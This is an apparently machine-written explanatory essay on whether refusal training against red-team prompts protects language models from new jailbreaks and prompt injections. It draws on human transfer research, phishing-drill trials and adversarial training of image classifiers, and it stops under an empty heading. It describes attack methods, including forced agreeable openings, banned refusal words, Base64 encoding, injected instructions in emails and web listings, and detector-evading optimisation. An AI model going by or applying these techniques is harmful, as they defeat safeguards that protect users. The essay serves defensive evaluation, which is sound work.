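# Does safety training on red-team prompts transfer to new real-world attacks?

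## What is trained, what attacks it, and how transfer is measured

Safety training teaches a language model to decline certain requests and ignore certain instructions. Much of the training material consists of red-team prompts, which are attacks that the developer's own testers or models write to find failures before outsiders do. Transfer is the extent to which this training also protects the model against attacks that outsiders write. Psychologists use the term for the carry-over of training from practised situations to others, whether similar or very different.

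### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing to guess the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the result will continue almost anything, harmful requests included. To make an assistant of it, the developer fine-tunes it: training continues on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. Refusal training adds harmful requests to that set and pairs them with refusals. Both sorts of example go through the same arithmetic. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training lowers the quantity

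$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is large when the model $\pi$ gives the target answer a low probability. Nothing in the formula marks an answer as a refusal or gives the reason for it. The model has to pick up from the examples alone what separates a request it should refuse from one it should answer.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on experiments from 2023, reports that making refusals about 5% of the fine-tuning data is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. That figure is for toxic prompts in general, so it is little evidence of how a model handles prompts designed to get past a refusal.

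Reinforcement learning from ratings usually comes next. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce answers that this second model scores highly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held two kinds of conversation. In one they asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other they tried to draw out something harmful and picked the more harmful answer, so the scoring model learned to give such answers low scores. Developers still treat helpfulness and safety separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a score for each, which developers add together as $\alpha R_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{safety}}$. The weight $\alpha$ is typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so helpfulness usually counts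 for more.

In adversarial training, the developer collects inputs that make the model fail, pairs each with the correct response, and retrains the model on the pairs. *CHASE* (2026) used adversarially rewritten harmful requests, none of which the starting model refused. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate to 48% but had trouble raising it further, because the model complied in most of its sampled answers, leaving few refusals to reward. A further stage sampled many answers to each rewritten request and fine-tuned the model on the confirmed refusals. Where the model had produced no refusal, another model wrote one. The 0% and 48% refusal rates were both measured on the kind of rewrites used in training.

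Commercial developers now report large gains from this kind of work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited new training techniques. OpenAI also runs separate classifiers around the model, so an attacker has to get past those as well as the trained refusals. A single refusal rate cannot show whether the gain came from broad protection or from familiarity with the styles of attack in the test.

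### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the definition that most later work follows, in which the user wants an answer to a request that the model would refuse and submits a modified version to get one.

The user is the victim of a prompt injection. A third party plants instructions in something the model reads while working for the user, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples: an apartment listing with text that makes the assistant recommend it regardless of what the user asked for, and an email that gets an assistant with inbox access to send the user's bank statements to a stranger. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that shared documents and code repositories can also contain injections. The attacker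 doesn't need to know who the victims are. Anthropic points out in its July 2026 system card (a public report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 5 that one planted text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

A model should decline a jailbreak, but when it encounters an injection it should normally continue with the user's task and ignore or flag the planted text. That text may look harmless, such as an instruction to recommend an apartment, so the model has to recognise where the instruction came from. Practice in refusing dangerous requests does not obviously help with that.

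### Two ways for trained refusals to fail

Wei and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced, but their explanation of why jailbreaks work is still used. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort attacks into the same two classes in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*.

Wei and colleagues call one failure "competing objectives". A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the first two objectives. One such attack asks the model to begin its answer with a phrase of cheerful agreement, which makes a refusal a very improbable continuation. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 22% of 32 test requests under this attack, compared with 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting. Another attack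 forbids words common in refusals. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

The other failure is mismatched generalization, in which safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. GPT-4 had evidently learned during its general training to read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols, but its safety training probably contained little or nothing in that form. When both request and answer were in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, but it was no safer by design. It mostly failed to make sense of the input, and 91% of its responses were unclear.

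These explanations lead to different expectations about transfer. If models fail because of mismatched generalization, safety training should protect mainly against attacks that resemble its examples, and more varied examples should extend that protection. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes this view, describing safety training on limited data as prone to overfitting to the patterns in that data. If models fail because of competing objectives, even attacks that resemble the training examples could succeed when the pull towards compliance is strong enough. Wei and colleagues attributed this failure to the training objective itself and did not expect more data or larger models to fix it.

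### Counting the failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which has a misleading name. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies generally report the share of goals achieved, where a goal is one harmful request, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. If the tester makes several attempts at each goal and counts it as achieved when any attempt works, the rate rises with the number of attempts.

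With independent tries that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported success on 89% of goals for one attack and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 answers to each request for the first attack and a single answer for the rival.

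An attacker may succeed just by repeating a harmful request, without disguising it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 harmful requests in their original wording on Llama 2, an old and small open model. None succeeded when the model answered each request once. When it answered each request 100 times, half of the requests succeeded, according to a judge model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The figure was 100% under a cruder judge that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

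So the judge matters about as much as the number of tries. In the same study, attacks that translated the request into a less widely used language succeeded on 96.0% of goals by the crude check and 2.7% by the judge model. Of 50 final answers the researchers read from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English. Judges can also distort a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail on 50% of goals and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other. Safety training changes how a model words its answers, which could change the judge's errors and account for some of an apparent improvement.

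The formula for repeated tries is only a guide, since requests differ in difficulty. Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on, and 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios. It did so in only 13, so the successes must have clustered in the easier ones. Success rates for an older model, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, also rose more slowly than the formula predicts. They were 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred, while the formula would give 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a general pattern in which the success rate averaged over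 many prompts approaches 100% along a power law, much more slowly than the exponential approach the formula implies for any one prompt. An attacker who learns from failed tries can do better than the formula predicts, because the chance of success then rises as the tries go on.

### The transfer ratio

Suppose that training lowers the attack success rate on trained attacks from $a_0$ to $a_1$, and the rate on new attacks from $b_0$ to $b_1$. The transfer ratio is the proportional fall on the new attacks divided by the proportional fall on the trained ones:

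$$T = \frac{(b_0-b_1)/b_0}{(a_0-a_1)/a_0}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model against role-play attacks. With one try per request, these attacks succeeded on 40% of requests before training and 4% after, a relative drop of 90%. Attacks in a style not used in training succeeded on 50% before and 35% after, a relative drop of 30%. The transfer ratio is the second drop divided by the first, 0.30/0.90, or one third. A ratio of 1 would mean that the protection carried over fully, 0 would mean that none of it did, and a negative ratio would mean that training made the model more vulnerable to new attacks.

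The ratio also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If the attacker gets ten independent tries at each request against the same invented model, and every request is equally hard, training cuts success on the trained attacks from 99% to 34% of requests, and on the new ones from 99.9% to 98.7%. The ratio drops from 0.33 to about 0.02, although the model is the same. The ratio can also mislead when the starting rate is low, since a rise from 1% to 2% on new attacks counts as a fall of minus 100%. Readers need the raw rates and the number of tries to interpret it.

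Measuring transfer also requires measuring over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything brings both attack success rates to zero and earns a transfer ratio of exactly 1. Real models show a milder form of this problem. They typically over-refuse requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as a shopkeeper's question, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, about which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that adversarial fine-tuning alone made models safer but clearly increased refusals of harmless requests. Mixing in an equal number of harmless requests written to resemble attacks reversed much of that increase, but the attack success rate on a public set of jailbreaks rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. Commercial models show the same trade-off. On Anthropic's test of cyber requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused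 92.4% of malicious requests and completed 91.6% of legitimate ones, while Claude Opus 5 refused 89.0% and completed 99.8%.

### Three tests of novelty

"New attack" can mean a new request in a known style, a new style, or an attack that someone has tailored to the defence. *Jailbroken* includes all three, and its results differ clearly between them.

The easiest test of transfer uses new requests in a known attack style. Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained its model Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. When they put their 32 main test requests into a popular role-play jailbreak, Claude refused all of them. It also refused all 317 requests in a further set that the researchers had not looked at while designing their attacks. Claude may have been reacting to the jailbreak's format, though, because it also refused a harmless control request presented in the same way.

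By contrast, new styles of attack that combined several simple techniques, including Base64 and the agreeable opening, drew harmful answers from Claude v1.3 on 66% to 84% of the 32 requests. Nobody outside Anthropic could test the same model without its role-play training, so these figures don't give a transfer ratio. The training may have lowered the rate a little or not at all.

Other attackers adapt to their target. Wei and colleagues simulated one by counting an attack as successful if any of 28 methods worked on a request. By that measure, it succeeded on all 32 requests against both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. This attacker could only choose from a fixed set of methods, but Zhang and colleagues gave theirs full access to the model and to the detector guarding it. They optimised each prompt to elicit a harmful answer and escape detection at once. Against one detector, the attack did both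 in 78% of cases on one model and 90% on another. A later section covers twelve defences that researchers retested against adaptive attacks.

Anthropic warns that static attack sets, fixed lists of attacks collected without regard to the defence, can give a false sense of security. Its results for Claude Opus 5 are consistent with this. An attacker using such a list succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, while the automated attacker in the coding test succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. The scenarios and the number of attempts differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of adapting. The automated attacker had also practised on earlier models in the same scenarios before being used on Opus 5, so it falls somewhere between a fixed list and an attack built for Opus 5. Anthropic also considers its adaptive tests harsher than real-world conditions, because real attackers seldom know the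 exact deployment and risk detection with each new attempt.

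## Models of transfer from human training, and the case of phishing drills

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, where training carries over to similar situations, from far transfer, where it carries over to dissimilar ones. Near transfer is common and far transfer often fails to appear, but psychologists have argued for more than a century about why. Their theories differ on what a learner carries from one situation to the next, and therefore on which new attacks a trained defence should stop. None of the theorists was writing about language models, so applying their work to refusal training takes some interpretation.

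### Shared elements and general principles

Around 1900, many teachers believed that practice at one demanding subject strengthened general faculties such as attention and memory. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this idea on simple tasks in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. In one experiment, people made 1,000 to 2,000 guesses at the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess. Before and after this training, they estimated the areas of other figures without feedback. All but one improved more on figures shaped like the training rectangles than on other shapes, and some did not improve on the test figures at all.

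The skill was uneven even within the training range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for figures with an area of 41, but 3.1 for figures with an area of 42. That jump is based on ten guesses at each size and could be due to chance. But four of six series of guesses had far more large jumps than chance would plausibly produce.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two share identical elements. An element could be a habit or a remembered fact. Someone who knows what a 49-square-centimetre rectangle looks like can use it to judge a triangle's area, and someone who has noticed that they tend to guess too low can correct for it with any shape. In a later experiment in the series, they had people practise marking every word containing both *e* and *s* on a page. They saw no reason to think such practice improves "observation"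 in general.

On this theory, refusal training protects against a new attack to the extent that the attack shares features with the training examples. A language model trained to refuse harmful role play should refuse a new harmful request in a role-play format, but would have little protection against the same request in an unfamiliar encoding. Protection should also vary within a single style of attack, as accuracy did between 41 and 42 square centimetres.

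The theory is hard to refute unless researchers list the shared elements beforehand, because they can explain almost any successful transfer afterwards by finding something the two tasks have in common. With attack prompts, the shared element might be a phrase, a format, a topic, or something as abstract as an attempt to get round a rule. If abstract features count, the theory hardly differs from its main rival.

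Charles Judd proposed that rival in 1908. He had two groups of schoolboys throw darts at an underwater target, which appeared out of place because water bends light. Only one group had been taught about this refraction beforehand. With the target 12 inches down, both groups did about equally well, since knowing the theory didn't replace practice at throwing. When Judd moved the target to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors. Judd published few figures. Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment with air rifles in 1941 and found only a modest advantage for boys who had learned the theory.

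Judd's explanation was that people transfer general principles. If the same is true of language models, a model that had learned why it should refuse certain requests could cope with new styles of attack. For prompt injections, the principle might be that text on a web page has no authority to give the model instructions. The equal scores at 12 inches suggest that two defences could have the same attack success rate on trained attacks even if only one had learned a principle. Only held-out attacks, which the developer keeps out of training and uses for testing, would reveal the difference. Asking the model to state the principle wouldn't show that it could use it, because the boys who knew about refraction still needed practice before they could apply what they knew.

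### Automatic and deliberate transfer

By the 1980s, research on transfer had produced many contradictory results. For example, some studies found that computer programming lessons made pupils better at planning and problem-solving elsewhere, while others found no such improvement. Salomon and Perkins argued in *Rocky Roads to Transfer* (1989) that transfer happens in two ways, which need different conditions.

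Perkins and Salomon called automatic transfer the "low road". Long and varied practice makes a behaviour habitual, and a new situation that resembles the old ones triggers it. *Teaching Transfer* (Perkins and Salomon, 1988) gives the example of a car driver who rents a small truck to move house and finds that driving it feels familiar. The "high road" takes deliberate effort. The learner works out an idea that is not tied to the original situation and applies it elsewhere. People can do this while learning, with later uses in mind, or when they meet a new problem and search their past experience for something that fits.

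Refusal training looks like a low-road method, since the model trains on many examples and becomes more likely to refuse whatever resembles them. More varied examples would widen the range of attacks it refuses. The theory also predicts over-refusal, because the model would refuse harmless requests with the same surface features. A high-road defence would have the model work out the purpose of a request before answering. That should help most with unfamiliar attacks, provided that the reasoning affects the answer and attackers cannot mislead the model.

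Salomon and Perkins offered their theory to make sense of existing results. Like the theory of identical elements, it is easy to apply after the fact, because a failure to transfer can be attributed to practice that wasn't varied enough or a learner who didn't think hard enough. A fair test would compare two defences trained on the same attacks, with only one trained to reason about the request.

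### Kinds of distance

A new situation can differ from the training in many ways. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, argue that the debate about far transfer has made little progress because researchers compared cases that differed from the training in different ways. They describe nine dimensions along which cases can differ. Three concern the content of the learning: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance measured, and how much the learner has to remember without a prompt. The other six concern context: subject area, physical place, time since training, purpose of the activity, social setting, and modality (such as writing or speech).

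Several of these have rough equivalents for a language model. A jailbreak in an image may contain the same request as a text prompt used in training and differ only in modality. A planted instruction in a code repository may use familiar wording but appear during a different kind of task. One of these attacks could fail where the other succeeds, so an average over both would not describe either one. Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. The same objection applies to a single transfer ratio if the new attacks are of different kinds.

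Their framework doesn't rank the dimensions, so it cannot predict which of the two attacks would get through. It does predict that researchers who vary one kind of novelty at a time will get different answers for different kinds.

### Practice that looks worse and works better

Drawing on experiments with physical and verbal skills, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argue in *New Conceptualizations of Practice* that methods which speed up improvement during practice often fail to produce lasting, transferable skill, though trainers usually assume that they do.

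In a 1979 experiment, Shea and Morgan taught people three sequences of arm movements. Those who practised one sequence at a time improved faster than those who practised all three in a random order. Ten days later the random-order group performed better, and it also did better on new sequences. In 1978, Kerr and Booth had eight-year-olds throw beanbags at a target on the floor. Children who had practised at two and four feet were more accurate at three feet than children who had practised only at three feet. Bjork (2018), in *Being Suspicious of the Sense of Ease*, warns trainers against trusting practice just because it feels easy.

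Training a defence on a mixture of attack styles should reduce the success rate of trained attacks more slowly than training on the same number of examples in one style, but should protect better against held-out styles. If so, a developer who compared training methods by their results on trained attacks would tend to choose the one that protects less well against new styles.

The benefit of practicing in random order may not carry over to language models. A common explanation for the benefit is that people who switch between tasks have to recall each one afresh, which strengthens their memory of it. Developers normally shuffle training examples anyway. The beanbag result is more relevant because it depends on the range of situations practiced.

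### The trainee and the workplace

In 1988, Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford reviewed research on workplace training and proposed a model with three inputs: the trainee's characteristics, including ability, personality and motivation; the design of the training; and the work environment, which covers support from managers and chances to use the new skill. All three affect how much people learn and remember. The trainee's characteristics and the work environment also directly affect whether people use the skill in their jobs and keep using it, so trainees can score very well on a test and still change little about how they work.

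Brian Blume and colleagues pooled 89 studies in 2010 to measure these influences. The correlation with transfer was 0.37 for cognitive ability, 0.34 for voluntary participation and 0.28 for conscientiousness. Motivation and a supportive workplace had weaker correlations of around 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation between trainees. Some of the studies measured both the influence and transfer by asking the same person at the same time, for example by having trainees rate their manager's support and their own use of the skill. Blume and colleagues found that this inflated the correlations.

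Most of the influences mattered more for open skills, such as leadership, than for closed skills, such as operating software. Open skills have no fixed procedure and have to be adapted to circumstances, so resisting unfamiliar attacks is an open skill. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of the work environment is everything the developer puts around it, including its instructions, its tools and any separate safeguards. Based on Baldwin and Ford's model, we would expect the same trained language model to resist attacks in one product and give way in another.

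### When training makes things worse

Negative transfer occurs when training makes performance worse in a new situation. Thorndike and Woodworth noted in 1901 that improvement in one mental function may injure another. Abraham Luchins gave the classic demonstration in 1942, using puzzles about measuring water. Given jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, a person can measure out 100 by filling the largest jar and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. Luchins set several puzzles with this solution, followed by one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. Many people used the long method again, although 23 minus 3 is enough. They then often failed a puzzle with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, where only the short method works. People who had not practised the long method usually found the short one.

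A trained defence could go wrong in a similar way. The milder failure is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. More seriously, the model could learn to rely on a cue that most of the training attacks contained. Attacks without that cue might then succeed more often than before training.

### Phishing drills

The phishing drill is the closest human parallel to adversarial training. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link, giving away a password or opening a malicious file. In a drill, employers send their staff harmless imitations. In embedded training, the most common form, anyone who falls for an imitation goes straight to a web page that explains the mistake. Phishing resembles prompt injection more than a jailbreak, because the message comes from a stranger during ordinary work.

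Early studies of embedded training were encouraging, but many took place in laboratories or lacked an untrained comparison group. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month experiment at a large company, which sent eight different imitation phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. The company randomly assigned half of them to see a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. Reading the page was voluntary. The employees in the training half did worse, taking 2,730 dangerous actions (about 4.6% of the emails they received), compared with 2,155 (3.7%) in the other half.

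The training may have caused negative transfer by giving people false confidence. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said that it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people who received the questionnaire completed it.

The same experiment tested a short warning at the top of suspicious emails. The third of the staff who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, while the third who saw short warnings took 998. The warnings helped far more than instruction after a mistake, though some of their effect may be artificial. The company put them only on its own simulated phishing emails, so staff could have learned that a warning meant a drill.

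A smaller trial at a Swiss company had a more favourable result. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent 4,554 employees three imitation phishing emails over six weeks. Among people who fell for at least one, 0.7% of those with embedded training (about one person) fell for all three, compared with 7.9% (about ten people) of those who got neither training nor notice that they had failed. Another group received only an email after a first failure, warning that a second would mean compulsory training. This group took dangerous actions about as often as the embedded training group and clicked on fewer links. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from the reminder and that the content of the lesson added little.

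The largest randomised trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly drills with 19,789 employees. The hospital system randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group, whose members saw only an error message if they clicked. Across the ten different emails in the drills, the control group clicked 13.8% of the time on average, and the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. There was also no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course and how often they clicked.

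The training had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between emails. An email about a login problem fooled 3.4% of the control group and about 1.1% of trained staff, a fall of two thirds. The most effective email, about a change to vacation policy, fooled 31.0% of the control group and 30.8% of trained staff. This variation fits Barnett and Ceci's objection to a single effect size, although the trial wasn't designed to find out why the training's effect differed between the two emails.

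Neither of the large trials yields a transfer ratio, because staff almost never saw the same email twice. The researchers therefore could not measure how much staff had improved on the emails used to train them. The weak results could mean that staff learned something but did not transfer it, or that they learned very little. Drills usually avoid repetition. In the year-long company programme described in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), for example, nobody received the same template more than once.

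The San Diego data point towards the second explanation. Over half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Among people who received interactive lessons, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had completed none. With static pages, each additional completed session was associated with about 18% higher odds of clicking. Neither comparison is randomised. Conscientious people may be more likely to finish a lesson, and only people who keep failing can complete several. Ho and colleagues think low engagement explains much of the gap between their results and those of laboratory studies, where volunteers spent several minutes on the material.

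One study measured the effect of similarity directly. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined records of 17 drills that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. They coded each email for five persuasion tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. For two consecutive emails with sets of tactics $c_1$ and $c_2$, they defined similarity as

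$$\frac{|c_1 \cap c_2|}{|c_1 \cup c_2|},$$

which is the number of tactics that appear in both emails divided by the number that appear in either. It is 0 for emails with no tactics in common and 1 for emails with identical sets.

People who clicked on one email, and so saw the training page, were more likely to click on the next one than people who had not clicked on the first. After adjustment for differences between employees, the gap was 4.1 percentage points when the two emails shared no tactics and 11.1 points when they used exactly the same ones. If staff had learned to recognise the tactics that fooled them, more overlap should have made the gap smaller. Their susceptibility to particular tactics appears to have transferred to the next email more than the training did. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory can accommodate this, since a bad habit can also be a shared element.

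These figures may be too high. Hydari and colleagues treat their method as giving an upper bound, and their two main estimates of the average gap were 1.4 and 7.1 points. Everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so the data cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. However, the gap seemed to vary by page, and was estimated to be close to zero for pages that combined an emotional appeal with clear instructions for reporting suspicious emails.

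### Replies from defenders of the drills

Companies that sell phishing training reject the pessimistic reading. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value*, Roger Grimes of the training company KnowBe4 writes that he doesn't see training making no difference to later clicks among customers who train and test their staff at least monthly. He adds that fewer than 3% of KnowBe4's customers have had a data breach while customers, whereas four in ten companies have one each year. KnowBe4's *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* reports that weekly tests were 2.74 times as effective at reducing risk as tests held less than once a quarter.

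KnowBe4 has far more data than any academic group, but its customers chose how much training to buy, and organisations that test their staff every week probably take security more seriously in other ways too. The San Diego drills ran about once a month, the minimum Grimes recommends, and their benefit was small. His reply is stronger against conclusions about training that continues for years, because the trial covered only eight rounds of emails.

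A more modest defence of training is that it adds something to technical protection. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and that even a very good filter could let through some 15,000 malicious ones. The health system's security chief, Scott Currie, still uses training alongside technology. At that volume, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points would prevent some harmful clicks, but it would not keep attackers out, since 56% of the staff in the trial clicked on at least one email over the eight rounds. Ho and colleagues doubt that such a small benefit justifies the cost and suggest spending on technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website.

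### Where the comparison with people may fail

An employee can close a training page after a few seconds, but a language model cannot skip its training, because the training procedure updates its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) after every batch of examples. If inattention is the main reason phishing drills do so little, adversarial training could work much better, as training did in the laboratory studies, where people took in the lesson and improved. The model could still learn the wrong lesson, such as to refuse all role play, even when it is harmless.

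People also forget their training. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which the gains from security training disappeared within one to five months. A model's parameters stay the same until the developer trains it again, so the time since training should matter much less. For the same reason, a deployed model cannot become more cautious after a failure, whereas the Swiss employees seem to have done so. The nearest equivalent of a reminder is a warning in the text the model reads, which would act at the moment of decision, like the warnings on suspicious emails.

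Other differences make the language model's position worse. Thorndike and Woodworth had no reason to look for the shapes their trainees would misjudge most badly, but an attacker does the equivalent, and does it after the training is over. Suppose there are $m$ styles of attack and style $i$ succeeds at a rate $b_i$ after training. Studies of transfer usually report something like the average,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i,$$

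whereas an attacker who can find the best style succeeds at the rate $\max_i b_i$. In San Diego, training lowered the average click rate across the ten emails by about an eighth. An attacker who knew to write about vacation policy would have lost less than 1% of their clicks. A theory can therefore be right about the typical new attack and still give a poor forecast of security. Real phishers choose their tactics too, so the drills probably flatter human training in the same way.

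Employees also differ from one another, so one who spots a phishing email can protect the rest by reporting it. In the first ETH Zurich study, about 10% of the reports of a simulated phishing email arrived within five minutes of its delivery, fast enough for a company to start blocking a real one. Copies of a language model, by contrast, share the same parameters, so an attack that works on one has a good chance of working on all the others. The attack is also likely to go unreported unless the developer has trained the model to report attacks or monitors it with another system.

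### Predictions for trained defences

More than one of these theories could be right about the same defence. The easiest way to tell them apart is by which results would count against each.

| Model | Expected result for a defence trained on known attacks | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical elements | Protection falls quickly as new attacks share fewer features with the trained ones | Strong protection against attacks that have little in common with the training |
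| General principle | Training on the reasons for refusing protects against new styles, even if it adds nothing on trained attacks | No advantage on new styles from learning the reasons |
| Automatic and deliberate transfer | Examples alone stop look-alike attacks and cause over-refusal; reasoning about the request helps with unfamiliar attacks | No advantage from reasoning on unfamiliar attacks |
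| Dimensions of distance | Protection depends on the way in which an attack is new | Similar transfer ratios for every kind of novelty |
| Varied practice | A mixture of styles gives slower progress in training and better protection against held-out styles | Equally good transfer from the same number of examples in one style |
| Trainee, training design and work environment | The same trained model resists attacks better in some products than in others | The same attack success rate wherever the model runs |
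| Negative transfer | Some new attacks succeed more often after training, or the model refuses more harmless requests | No increase in either |

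## Early tests: image classifiers, a violence filter and a planted trigger

Before chat models existed, researchers developed adversarial training for image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. The change is called a perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. The obvious remedy was to train classifiers on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This raised the question of transfer early, because an attacker can always compute a perturbation that the training didn't include.

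### Training against the worst perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what this training should achieve. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, which is large when a network with parameters $\theta$ gives the wrong label to an image $x$ whose true label is $y$. Let $S$ be the set of perturbations $\delta$ open to the attacker. In their experiments, $S$ contained every change that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. The objective is

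$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation in $S$ that most increases the given network's loss on an image. The developer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average across images. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no perturbation in $S$ can fool the network on that image. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside $S$.

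Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack. The attack that needs the least computation takes one step. It calculates the gradient to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Mądry and colleagues instead used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps from a random starting point and moves the result back into $S$ whenever it falls outside. They reran this attack on the current network throughout training.

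Training on the one-step attack had looked successful, but networks trained on large one-step perturbations had no resistance to the multi-step attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). A network can lower its loss on one-step perturbations either by becoming robust or by weakening the attack, and the training objective rewards both equally. It weakens the attack by developing a sharply curved loss around each image, so that the gradient there points in a nearly useless direction.

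Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a network trained to label ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under the one-step attack, the network mislabelled 69.6% of images before adversarial training and 26.6% after it, close to its 22.0% error rate on unaltered images. They then changed the attack only by adding a small random step before the gradient calculation, to get away from the curved region. Under this attack, the error rate was 80.0% without adversarial training and 64.8% with it. If every error counts as a successful attack, the transfer ratio is about 0.3.

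Tramèr and colleagues tried to repair the method by adding perturbations computed on other, fixed networks, so the network being trained could not affect their strength. This worked against attacks that also used perturbations from other networks. Under the most damaging perturbations from networks not used in training, a larger classifier had an error rate of 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary one-step training and 44.4% with no adversarial training. It also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers had to submit their perturbations without interacting with the defences. Attackers with full access to the network could still compute new perturbations that fooled it about as easily as before.

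Training on perturbations optimised as the network learned held up much better. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On small colour photographs, they trained with a seven-step attack, and the network scored 50.0% against seven steps, 45.8% against twenty, and 46.8% against an attack that maximised a different loss. The protection carried over almost completely to other ways of searching the same set $S$, but the network still mislabelled more than half the photographs under the strongest attack. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 95.2% to 87.3%, and on the digits the protection collapsed soon after $\varepsilon$ passed the value used in training.

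*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same lesson to language models. Training on fixed or weak attacks fails quickly against adaptive ones. Only training on attacks optimised inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack in the loop. OpenAI now uses a version of this approach, training its agents against an automated attacker. The set $S$ is much harder to define for language than for images. A limit on pixel changes is one line of mathematics, but no such formula covers all the ways of disguising a harmful request.

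### From one kind of perturbation to another

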